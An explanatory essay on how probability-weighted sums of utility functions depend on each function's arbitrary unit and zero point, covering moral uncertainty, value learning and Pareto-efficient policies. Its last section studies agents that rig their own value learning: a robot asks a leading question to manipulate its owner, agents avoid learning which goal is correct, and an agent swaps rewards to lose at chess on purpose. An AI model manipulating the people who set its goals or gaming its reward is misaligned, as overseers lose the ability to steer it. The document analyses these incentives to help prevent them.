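# Why probability-weighted sums of utility functions depend on each function's arbitrary scale

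## What is a utility function, and what does it mean to average several of them?

In decision theory, a utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. When the agent is unsure what its options will lead to, it prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Economists use utility functions to model people's choices under risk, and AI researchers use them to specify what a system should aim at.

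Sometimes an agent does not know which utility function to act on. A person may be unsure how much the suffering of animals counts, and an AI system may be unsure what people want from it. One natural response is to give each candidate function a probability, multiply each option's utility under that function by the probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. But preferences do not completely determine the numbers in a utility function. Whoever writes one down must also choose where to put zero and how large to make a unit, just as the designer of a thermometer must choose a zero and the size of a degree. The total depends on the choices made for each candidate function.

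### Lotteries and the four axioms

Utility theory starts from preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the outcomes need not be sums of money. Bonanno (2015), a game theory textbook, gives the example of someone deciding whether to insure a bicycle. A thief either steals the bicycle within the year or does not, and the owner can take the probability of theft from local records or estimate it personally. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome, and the outcomes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries.

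We need to bring in chance because a ranking of outcomes alone gives no basis for averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3. The second gives an even chance of two others numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, we can renumber the top outcome from 5 to 10 without changing anything about the agent, and the second lottery then has the higher average, 5 to 3.

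The way out is to ask how the agent ranks lotteries as well as outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), made it the basis of modern utility theory. They put four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
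- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when the same chance of some third prize C dilutes both.

Philosophers dispute several of these, and the disputes matter here because values that break an axiom have no utility function of this kind to put into a sum. A moral outlook on which some goods are simply incomparable breaks Completeness. An outlook on which some wrong is infinitely bad will typically break Continuity, since no chance of that wrong, however small, could be worth an ordinary gain. (Many people would say the same about risking death for $10. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, they would still cross a street to pick up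 a $10 bill.)

Independence has the best-known counterexample, from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Removing the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share leaves a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people then prefer the chance of $2,500. Only the common part has changed, so an agent who satisfies Independence could not have both preferences.

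### The theorem, and how to measure a utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has an existence part and a uniqueness part. Existence: an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility. Uniqueness: another function u′ represents the same preferences exactly when

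u′ = a·u + b, for some number a greater than 0 and any number b.

Replacing u by a·u + b is called a positive affine transformation.

An example with three holiday destinations shows where a and b come from. Suppose, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. To find out how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the traveller's utility scale. So if we assign Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 1/4·0 + 3/4·1 = 0.75.

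The traveller's answer fixes the 3/4. It does not fix the 0 and the 1, which were a free choice. Other end values do just as well:

| Outcome | Ends set at 0 and 1 | Ends set at 1 and 5 | Ends set at −10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 | 20 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 30 |

The middle column of numbers is 4·u + 1 and the last is 40·u − 10, where u is the function with end values of 0 and 1. All three columns describe the same traveller and predict the same choice from any set of lotteries. Choosing the two end values sets both the zero point and the unit. With end values of 0 and 1, the zero point is Amsterdam and the unit is the whole step from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With end values of 1 and 5, the unit is a quarter of that step and the zero point is one unit below Amsterdam.

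The method works for any finite number of outcomes. According to Bonanno, m outcomes require at most m − 1 questions, one for the ranking and one for the indifference probability of each outcome between the best and the worst.

Both halves of the uniqueness claim have short proofs. The first half is that multiplying a utility function u by a positive number a and adding a constant b preserves the preferences it represents. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so the expectation of a·u + b is a times the expectation of u, plus b, and the lotteries stay in the same order. The second half is that no other change preserves the preferences, and Bonanno sets out a proof. Suppose two functions represent the same preferences, and rescale each so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the rescaled functions differed somewhere, one might give an outcome 0.7 and the other 0.6.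 A lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst has an expected utility of 0.7 on both functions. The agent would be indifferent between this lottery and the outcome according to the first function but prefer the lottery according to the second, so the two functions could not represent the same preferences. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes both parts of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

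### What the numbers mean

A scale whose zero point and unit are arbitrary is called an interval scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are familiar examples. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit. But if one day's rise in temperature is twice another's in Celsius, it is also twice the other's in Fahrenheit.

Utilities behave the same way. In every column of the table, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, so this ratio is a fact about the traveller. Ratios of differences within one function are meaningful, but the levels themselves are not. Cardiff is "five times as good" as Amsterdam only in the column that runs from 1 to 5, and Amsterdam is "bad" (has a negative utility) only in the column that starts at −10.

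Differences in utility also cannot be compared between two functions. A second traveller might have the same ranking and also be indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case, Cardiff may be a dream come true for one of them and the best of a bad lot for the other. Their preferences over lotteries are identical, so no question about lotteries could reveal this difference. If only one of them can go to Cardiff and the other goes to Bangkok, their utility functions cannot determine which arrangement contains more total satisfaction without a further assumption about how the two scales relate.

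The theorem does not settle whether utilities also measure a real quantity, such as welfare or moral value. Bonanno treats a utility function only as a tool for representing a ranking. A utilitarian may independently measure how good an outcome is by its total welfare, but the axioms still do not require an outcome with twice the welfare to have twice the utility. A utilitarian who is cautious about risks to total welfare would use a utility function that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases.

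### Averaging over value hypotheses

Now let the agent be unsure which utility function is right. Each candidate is a value hypothesis, and the probability that the agent gives to the i-th of them is its credence, p_i. The credences add up to 1. If u_i(x) is the utility of outcome x on hypothesis i, the mixture is

U(x) = p_1·u_1(x) + p_2·u_2(x) + … + p_n·u_n(x),

and the agent picks the option with the highest expected U. The mixture is itself a function from outcomes to numbers. An agent that maximizes its expectation therefore satisfies all four axioms, whatever units the candidates came in, and checking the agent's choices for consistency will never expose a badly chosen unit.

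Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave an early statement of the idea for artificial agents. *Value learning*, a page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, recounts the argument. Dewey objected to plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward, because maximizing specific rewards can fail to achieve what people value. Dewey proposed that designers instead supply a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution that gives each one a probability based on the agent's interactions so far. The agent weights the functions by these probabilities, so what it learns about human values changes what it pursues. Each function in the pool is a set of numbers with a zero point and a unit already chosen, but two functions that differ only by a factor of ten represent exactly the same preferences.

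Philosophers studying moral uncertainty reached the same formula. They call the number that a moral theory gives an option its choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule that a morally uncertain person should maximize expected choiceworthiness, provided that each theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale and that the amounts can be compared across theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) writes the interval-scale condition as k·CW + c with k > 0, which is the same positive affine transformation in different notation.

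One could avoid averaging by following whichever theory seems most likely. MacAskill and Ord object that this rule depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory would act as a utilitarian. If that person then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, they would follow the rival instead, though none of their moral opinions has changed. The rule also ignores stakes. It looks reckless to choose an act that is permissible on a theory with 51% credence but gravely wrong on one with 49%, when the alternative is at worst slightly wrong.

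MacAskill and Ord's positive argument is an analogy with ordinary uncertainty about facts. Sophie is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. They argue that it would be odd if she had to find out which kind of doubt she has before deciding whether to eat chicken.

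### Two kinds of uncertainty

The analogy needs care because a single utility function supplies every number in the calculation when only the facts are in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will partially relieve it, or with drug B or C. One of B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If death counts as −100, a perfect cure as 100 and partial relief as 90, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0 and A has 90, so Jill should prescribe A. Doubling every utility and adding 7 changes the expected utilities to 7 for B and C and 187 for A, so she should still prescribe A, as the uniqueness theorem guarantees.

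When values are in doubt, each hypothesis brings its own function. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. If Anne gets all of it, she survives with a welfare of 50 and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets all of it, she survives with 100 and Anne dies. Splitting the drug leaves each with 49. Susan gives equal credence to the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and to the view that it counts as much as human welfare. The mixture then looks like this:

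| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value | Chimpanzee welfare has full value | Mixture at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting wins by a clear margin, and MacAskill and Ord reach the same verdict. But we can add the columns only because they share a unit in this case. Susan has no doubt about how much Anne's welfare matters, so a point of her welfare is worth the same in both columns.

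Comparing losses is harder in other moral disagreements. Suppose someone can save five people by killing one, and divides their credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a deontological theory, one based on duties, that prohibits killing the innocent. On utilitarianism, refusing to kill means a net loss of four lives, while on the deontological theory, killing violates a constraint. Taking the average requires knowing which loss is greater, and this can't be determined from either theory's own ranking of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, conclude that no such comparison is possible and that one should not average over moral theories at all. MacAskill and Ord also restrict their rule to cases where the theories can be compared.

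It helps to write the missing information into the formula. Let v_i be the i-th hypothesis's utility function in its native scale, the numbers in which someone happened to write it down first. Before adding it to the others, the agent converts it:

u_i = a_i·v_i + b_i, with a_i greater than 0.

The scale factor a_i is the number of common units that one native unit of hypothesis i is worth, and the constant b_i sets its zero point. Put into the mixture, this gives

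U(x) = p_1·a_1·v_1(x) + … + p_n·a_n·v_n(x) + (p_1·b_1 + … + p_n·b_n).

The bracket at the end is the same for every outcome, so the constants in this formula don't affect comparisons between options, though they can when the credences depend on what the agent does. But changing one scale factor relative to the others can change which option ranks highest. Only the ratios of the scale factors matter, and a_i/a_j is the exchange rate between two hypotheses. If v_1 counts human lives saved and v_2 counts species preserved, an exchange rate a_2/a_1 of 1,000 means that, before weighting by credence, one species on the second hypothesis counts as much as 1,000 lives on the first. Changing the rate to 10 would not change the preferences that v_1 and v_2 represent.

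## Why does rescaling one utility function change the agent's choice?

Suppose the agent is comparing two options, X and Y. Subtracting one total from the other removes the additive constants:

U(X) − U(Y) = p_1·a_1·(v_1(X) − v_1(Y)) + … + p_n·a_n·(v_n(X) − v_n(Y)).

The agent prefers X to Y when the sum of the hypotheses' contributions is positive. Each hypothesis contributes the product of its credence, its scale factor and the difference between the utilities of X and Y on its original scale. The hypothesis's preferences determine the sign of that difference but don't determine the scale factor.

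If every hypothesis ranks X above Y, every term is positive and X wins whatever the scale factors are. They matter when the hypotheses disagree. Take two hypotheses, and let the second favour X by G of its native units while the first favours Y by L of its own. Then X wins when

(p_2/p_1)·(a_2/a_1) > L/G.

The left side is the odds of the second hypothesis times its exchange rate against the first, so doubling the exchange rate has the same effect as doubling the odds.

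### Effective weights

The same holds for any number of hypotheses. Define the effective weight of hypothesis i as its credence times its scale factor, divided by the total over all hypotheses:

w_i = p_i·a_i / (p_1·a_1 + … + p_n·a_n).

The agent prefers X to Y when the differences v_i(X) − v_i(Y), each multiplied by its effective weight w_i, have a positive sum. Dividing by a positive total doesn't change the sign of that sum. The effective weights add up to 1, and they affect every choice as credences would if the native scales already shared a unit.

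Multiplying one scale factor, a_i, by k multiplies the ratio of w_i to every other weight by k and leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged. Multiplying the prior odds of hypothesis i by k, while keeping the other credences in proportion, has the same effect. For example, an agent with 10% credence in a hypothesis and a scale factor of 9 for it (and 1 for its only rival) chooses exactly as if it had 50% credence and both scale factors were 1. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, points out a close parallel in ordinary decisions under uncertainty. If a person's utilities have different scales in different states of the world, those scale factors have "exactly the same effects as beliefs", which raises the question of whether choices could ever distinguish them from beliefs.

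"A larger unit" can mean a larger unit of measurement or a larger scale factor, and because these have opposite effects, the direction is easy to get wrong. A larger unit of measurement gives smaller numbers, as when 5,000 metres becomes 5 kilometres. So if we count a big step in one hypothesis's values as one common unit, that hypothesis's numbers shrink and it loses weight. A larger scale factor makes the numbers grow, so the hypothesis gains weight.

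### An example in which the choice flips

In *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, Mennen gives an example with three outcomes, A, B and C. The agent knows that it prefers B to A and C to B, but it doesn't know how much better C is. On the first hypothesis, the difference in utility between A and C is twice the difference between A and B. On the second, it is ten times the difference between A and B. The agent gives each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. It can choose either B for certain or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A.

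If we scale both utility functions so that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, then C is worth 2 on the first hypothesis and 10 on the second. The lottery is worth 0.2·2 = 0.4 on the first and 0.2·10 = 2 on the second. The average is 1.2, which is more than B's 1, so the agent takes the lottery.

But we could equally use the whole step from A to C as the unit. The values become (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1). B now averages 0.3 and the lottery is worth 0.2 under both hypotheses, so the agent takes B. The preferences under each hypothesis are unchanged, and the credences are still 1/2 each. The table adds a third convention, with the step from B to C as the unit.

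| Step that counts as one unit | a_1 | a_2 | Effective weight of second hypothesis | B for certain | Lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.2 | Lottery |
| A to C | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | B |
| B to C | 1 | 1/9 | 1/10 | 0.56 | 0.31 | B |

Changing the unit from the utility difference between A and B to the difference between A and C divides the first hypothesis's utilities by two and the second's by ten. Because the second divisor is five times as large, the second hypothesis's effective weight falls from 1/2 to 1/6.

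With A-to-B as the unit, B is ahead by 0.6 on the first hypothesis and the lottery is ahead by 1 on the second. The lottery wins when w_2·1 is greater than (1 − w_2)·0.6, or when w_2 is above 3/8. Effective weight equals credence in this unit, so the agent takes the lottery once its credence in the second hypothesis passes 3/8. With A-to-C as the unit, it needs a credence above 3/4, so an agent that is 70% confident that C is ten times as far from A as B is would still turn the lottery down.

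Familiarity might help us choose one of these units. Mennen suggests that we usually know more about the relative value of familiar options. If the agent deals with A and B all the time and has hardly thought about C, its doubt is probably about C, which seems to favor holding the utility difference between A and B fixed. Mennen adds that this approach is hard to make precise and doesn't help when B and C are both unfamiliar.

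### Small credences and large numbers

In the example, the scale factors differ by at most a factor of nine. Moral theories can differ in scale by much more, and then a theory that the agent hardly believes can determine its choice. Armstrong, in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, describes an agent that is unsure whether to maximize the average welfare of everyone who exists or the total. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. The options score 10 and 1 on the average view, and 10 and 1,000 on the total view. With 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, the probability-weighted sum is 10 for the single person and 10.99 for the thousand people, so the agent creates the thousand people.

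Armstrong then adds a third view, exponential utilitarianism, on which the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by two to the power of its size. Two to the power of 10,000 has more than three thousand digits, so if the agent has the option of creating ten thousand people, this view determines its choice even at the smallest credence anyone would realistically assign.

These results depend on the decision to use each view's native numbers as much as on how much is at stake according to each view. If we count ten units of total welfare as one common unit, the options score 1 and 100 on the total view, and the single person wins by 9.91 to 1.99. An advocate of the total view could complain that we have rigged the calculation against it, but the same complaint could be made about the original numbers. In a similar example from Mennen, two people want to maximize the sum of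 their utilities. One assigns the values (0, 1, 3) to three states of the world, and the other assigns (0, 2000, 1000). The second state wins by 2,001 to 1,003. The first person objects that the other has multiplied everything by a thousand. If we replace the other person's values with (0, 2, 1), the third state wins by 4 to 3. A single agent that gives each function a credence of 1/2 ranks the states by the same sums. Mennen says in the discussion below the post that there is no such thing as an unweighted sum.

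### How much the exchange rates leave open

The scale factors can change the agent's choice, but this would be less worrying if they could do so only within narrow limits. To see how wide the limits are, suppose an agent has equal credence in two hypotheses and must choose among three policies, which are complete plans for what to do in each situation. On the hypotheses' native scales, the policies are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). The first and third policies are each perfect on one hypothesis and useless on the other, while the second is a good compromise.

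If r is the exchange rate a_2/a_1, the policies score 1, 0.7 + 0.7r and r, in units of the first hypothesis and leaving out the common factor of 1/2. The agent chooses the first policy when r is below 3/7, the third when r is above 7/3, and the compromise in between. Changing r can therefore make the agent choose any of the three policies, even if its credences and its preferences on each hypothesis stay the same.

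The middle range is wide enough that an agent could misjudge an exchange rate of 1 by a factor of two in either direction and still choose the compromise. Each policy's total score changes smoothly with r, but the choice changes only at the two thresholds. An agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of the exchange rate to know what to do, and a rough idea may be enough.

All three policies are Pareto-efficient, meaning that for each one, no other policy is at least as good on every hypothesis and better on at least one. The weighted sum never selects an inefficient policy as long as every credence and scale factor is above zero, because the policy that improves on it would have a higher sum. If the agent also had a policy worth (0.6, 0.6), the agent would reject it at every exchange rate. Whether the formula also excludes some efficient policies depends on whether the agent can randomize.

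Suppose first that the agent can't randomize, and that the compromise is worth only (0.4, 0.4). The compromise now beats the first policy only if r is above 3/2, and it beats the third only if r is below 2/3. No exchange rate satisfies both conditions, so the agent never chooses the compromise, even though it is Pareto-efficient among the three policies. Now suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the first policy and the third. The toss has an expected value of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both hypotheses, so the compromise is no longer efficient and the formula correctly excludes it.

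In the general case, we can plot each policy as a point, with its value under each hypothesis on a separate axis. Randomizing between policies fills in the straight lines between their points. If there are finitely many policies to mix, the result is a convex polytope, a shape with corners, flat sides and no dents. At any efficient point, we can lay a straight edge against the outside of the shape, and the edge's slope gives weights at which that point has the highest sum. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the achievable values form a polytope, every efficient policy is optimal for some set of weights that are all positive. The paper also proves that the values form a polytope in a standard model of planning over time, with finitely many states and actions, when the hypotheses agree about what each action leads to and differ only about how good the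 results are. The hypotheses meet this condition when an agent is uncertain only about values.

Suppose that the weights w_1, …, w_n select some policy. An agent with any positive credences p_1, …, p_n can produce these weights by setting each scale factor a_i to w_i/p_i. For example, an agent with 99% credence in the first hypothesis and 1% in the second still chooses the compromise worth (0.7, 0.7) at any exchange rate between about 42 and 231. So without some limit on the exchange rates, the credences rule out no efficient policy. Up to ties, this is the same result that Armstrong states, that every Pareto outcome maximizes the credence-weighted sum under some normalization (a rule for choosing the scale factors). Rules such as range normalization, which sets each function's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1, are attempts to pick one of these normalizations.

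Even with randomization, the result has two limits. The first arises when options vary continuously. Suppose the efficient options trace a quarter of a circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Near (1, 0), a small loss on the first hypothesis brings a much larger gain on the second, so the agent will choose exactly (1, 0) only if the second hypothesis has zero weight. Grand-Clément notes that zero weights may be necessary whenever the set of values is convex but not a polytope. Since scale factors are always positive, rescaling can bring the agent's choice as close to such a point as we like, but never exactly to it.

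The other limit is that a range of policies ties along a flat side. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, both actions and every random mixture of them score 0.5. At any other weights, one of the two actions alone scores highest. So no weights make the even mixture, worth (0.5, 0.5), the unique best choice.

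For this reason, Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best achievable value by a weight, then minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, it selects the even mixture. When the agent can't randomize, the rule can also select efficient policies that a weighted sum misses, like the compromise worth (0.4, 0.4). But it still depends on each utility function's scale, because multiplying a function by ten multiplies its shortfalls by ten, which is the same as multiplying its weight by ten. The rule also violates the Independence axiom, since the agent is indifferent between the two actions but prefers a coin toss between them to either one.

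### Why more evidence does not fix the scale

More observations won't settle the exchange rates between an agent's utility functions, because Bayesian updating changes only the credences. It multiplies each p_i by the likelihood of the evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if hypothesis i is true, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. This multiplies the ratio w_i/w_j by the ratio of the two likelihoods and leaves the scale factors unchanged.

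Suppose two agents face the earlier choice between B and the lottery. One uses the A-to-B step as its unit and the other uses the A-to-C step. Both begin with credences of 1/2, then see evidence that is four times as likely on the second hypothesis as on the first. The effective weight of the second hypothesis rises from 1/2 to 4/5 for the first agent and from 1/6 to 4/9 for the second. Both weights are above 3/8, so both agents now take the lottery. But their effective odds still differ by a factor of five because they still use different scales. If the chance of C is cut from 20% to 15%, the first agent still takes the lottery while the second goes back to B.

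Evidence can make the disagreement irrelevant by settling which hypothesis is true. As the agent's credence in one hypothesis approaches 1, that hypothesis's effective weight also approaches 1 for any fixed scale factors. But the larger a hypothesis's scale factor, the stronger the evidence against it must be before the agent can ignore it, and the agent has to act in the meantime.

The agent can't learn the scale from evidence about what people prefer. It could split the second hypothesis into two versions, one with a scale factor of 1 and the other with a scale factor of 5, and divide the hypothesis's credence between them. But both versions represent the same preferences, so they predict the evidence equally well, and the evidence never changes how the credence is divided. If each version starts with half of the hypothesis's credence, the agent will always behave as if the scale factor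 were 3.

The same gap remains in the value-learning agents that Dewey proposed. In *Value loading*, Dewey gives the example of an AI that completely trusts its programmers, who say that cake is better than death. Their statement supports a utility function that ranks cake above death, but it supports the same function multiplied by ten just as strongly. Dewey lists defining the probability that a utility function is correct and summing the functions as separate difficulties, and describes the second as a problem of moral uncertainty.

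The argument assumes that the evidence bears only on preferences. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a similar agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true utility function. If a reward is supposed to equal the utility, then u and 5·u predict different rewards, and the agent can tell them apart. The unit then comes from whoever chose the scale of the reward signal.

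In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study a machine that acts for several people, called principals, who have different utility functions and beliefs. They show that a policy that is Pareto-efficient for two principals is also optimal for a single agent that is unsure which principal's beliefs and utility function are correct and uses the principals' weights as its probabilities. As observations come in, each principal's weight grows or shrinks according to how well that principal's beliefs predicted them.

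In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value getting no cake at 0, half at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot starts with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights shift to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it. Multiplying Bob's utilities by five changes neither his preferences nor the weights, but splitting the cake now scores 0.9·20 + 0.1·100 = 28, so Alice has to share even though she was right about the colour. The robot's decision therefore depends on the scale used for Bob's utilities.

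### Deciding whether to find out more

The scale factors also affect whether an agent looks for evidence. A plan to gather information specifies an action for each possible observation, so it is a policy like any other. Its total score is the sum of p_i·a_i·V_i over the hypotheses, where V_i is the plan's expected value in native units if hypothesis i is true. V_i accounts for the probability of each observation under that hypothesis. The credences p_i and scale factors a_i again appear only as products.

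Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, develops a decision theory for someone who learns their own preferences by trying things out. Houlding constructs commensurable utilities, meaning utilities on a common scale, as part of the theory's foundations, and addresses the value of information later. This order makes sense because the agent needs a common scale to work out what information is worth to it.

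Suppose the agent in Mennen's example can ask someone who knows which hypothesis is true, but asking carries some risk that the agent ends up with A whatever it does. An informed agent will take B if the first hypothesis is true and the lottery if the second is. With A-to-B as the unit, being informed is worth (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, against 1.2 for taking the lottery without asking, so the agent will accept a risk of up to 20%. With A-to-C as the unit, being informed is worth (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, against 0.3 for taking B without asking, so the agent will accept a risk of only up to about 14%. If the actual risk is 17%, the agent will ask under the first choice of unit but not the second.

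## When does the zero point matter as well as the unit?

The constants b_i, which set the hypotheses' zero points, add the same total, p_1·b_1 + … + p_n·b_n, to every option, so they have no effect on the agent's choice. This holds only if the credences are the same whichever option the agent picks. An agent that learns its values while it acts may break that condition. Suppose it judges each option by the values it will hold afterwards, and let p_i(x) be the credence in hypothesis i that it expects to end up with if it chooses x. With two hypotheses, the constants then contribute

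(p_2(x) − p_2(y))·(b_2 − b_1)

to the comparison of x with y. This is zero if both options lead to the same expected credence, or if the two constants are equal. Otherwise, the constants give the agent a reason to steer itself toward the hypothesis with the higher one.

### Acts that change what the agent values

Suppose a household robot will adopt whichever goal its owner names, cooking or cleaning, and expects to achieve a utility of 1 on whichever goal it adopts. If it asks a neutral question, the owner gives each answer with probability 1/2. If it asks a leading question, the owner always says "cleaning", but asking this way reduces the robot's utility by 0.1. The neutral question has an expected utility of 1/2·1 + 1/2·1 = 1 and the leading question has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot asks the neutral question.

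Adding 10 to every value of the cleaning function changes no preference about cleaning, but it makes the neutral question worth 1/2·1 + 1/2·11 = 6 and the leading question worth 11 − 0.1 = 10.9, so the robot manipulates its owner. Any constant above 0.2 is enough, because half of the constant only has to exceed the 0.1 subtracted for the leading question. Multiplying the cleaning function by anything above 1.2 has the same effect, so both the zero point and the unit matter in this situation.

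Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analyses this kind of manipulation. In the main example, an agent assigns credence 1/2 to a utility function that counts cakes and 1/2 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which function is right. Suppose it already knows the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain uncertain and cause three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5·3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. But if we add a constant c to the cake function, asking is worth 1 + c and not asking is worth 1.5 + c/2, so the agent prefers to ask whenever c is above 1.

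The constants cancel again if the agent judges the future by its present credences, but Armstrong shows that such an agent can refuse to learn. Even if it has no idea what the answer will be, it gives only half weight to the cake or the deaths that it will produce after asking. It therefore values asking at 0.5·0.5 + 0.5·1.5 = 1 and not asking at 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that uses the credences it will have after hearing the answer values asking at 0.5·1 + 0.5·3 = 2, so it asks.

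### Why learning a fixed fact is different

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to shift its own credence in a fixed fact. Let h be the fact, and suppose the agent is about to observe whether o is true. Its expected future credence in h is

P(h|o)·P(o) + P(h|not o)·P(not o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not o) = P(h).

The agent may expect its credence to move a long way, but the possible increases and decreases must balance on average. If it knew the evidence was going to favour h, it would already have raised its credence. Choosing which evidence to collect doesn't change this, because the equation holds for any observation, provided the agent's choice doesn't affect h.

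If the owner's goal is a fixed fact, a Bayesian robot knows that the leading question gets the answer "cleaning" whatever the goal is, so the answer gives it no evidence and its credences stay at 1/2. Adding 10 to the cleaning function then adds 5 to the value of either question, and the robot has no reason to manipulate. The original robot behaves differently because the owner's answer sets its goal instead of providing evidence about one. Armstrong's remedy is to require that no action change the agent's expected credence in any utility function, which is the same law that applies to facts. The law must also hold conditional on every fact, because otherwise the agent can avoid statements such as "the right goal is the harder one".

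*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a theory of agents that learn and act at the same time. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so the agent is discovering a fact. It calls the process unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the expected reward function, which is the probability-weighted average of the candidates. With two candidates, an unriggable process gives each the same expected credence under every policy, so the constants cancel.

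In the running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and the answer of the parent they ask determines both the career and the reward function that applies. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, but asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 on either function. The child asks the mother, because that gives 9 and asking the father gives 1. Yet each function scores asking the father higher, with 10 instead of 9 on the banker function and 1 instead of 0 on the doctor function. If we subtract 9 from the banker function, asking the mother gives 0, and the child asks the father.

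They prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make this kind of sacrifice, choosing an option that is certain to be worse according to every candidate reward function. The relabelling may replace the original reward functions with quite different ones, so the theorem covers more than shifts of the zero point.

They also trained agents in a small grid world where each move has a reward of −0.1, money is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. As long as it asked nobody, it kept a credence of 1/2 in the banker function, so it valued going straight to the money at 1/2·10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It earned −0.1 on the doctor function, when it could have earned 0.9. Whether the agent avoids asking also depends on the zero point. If we subtract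 9 from the banker function's total for each episode, going straight to the money is worth only 0.4, while asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope is worth 0.7.

Cancelling the constants doesn't remove every incentive to manipulate. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the constants don't affect the decision. The agent makes the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

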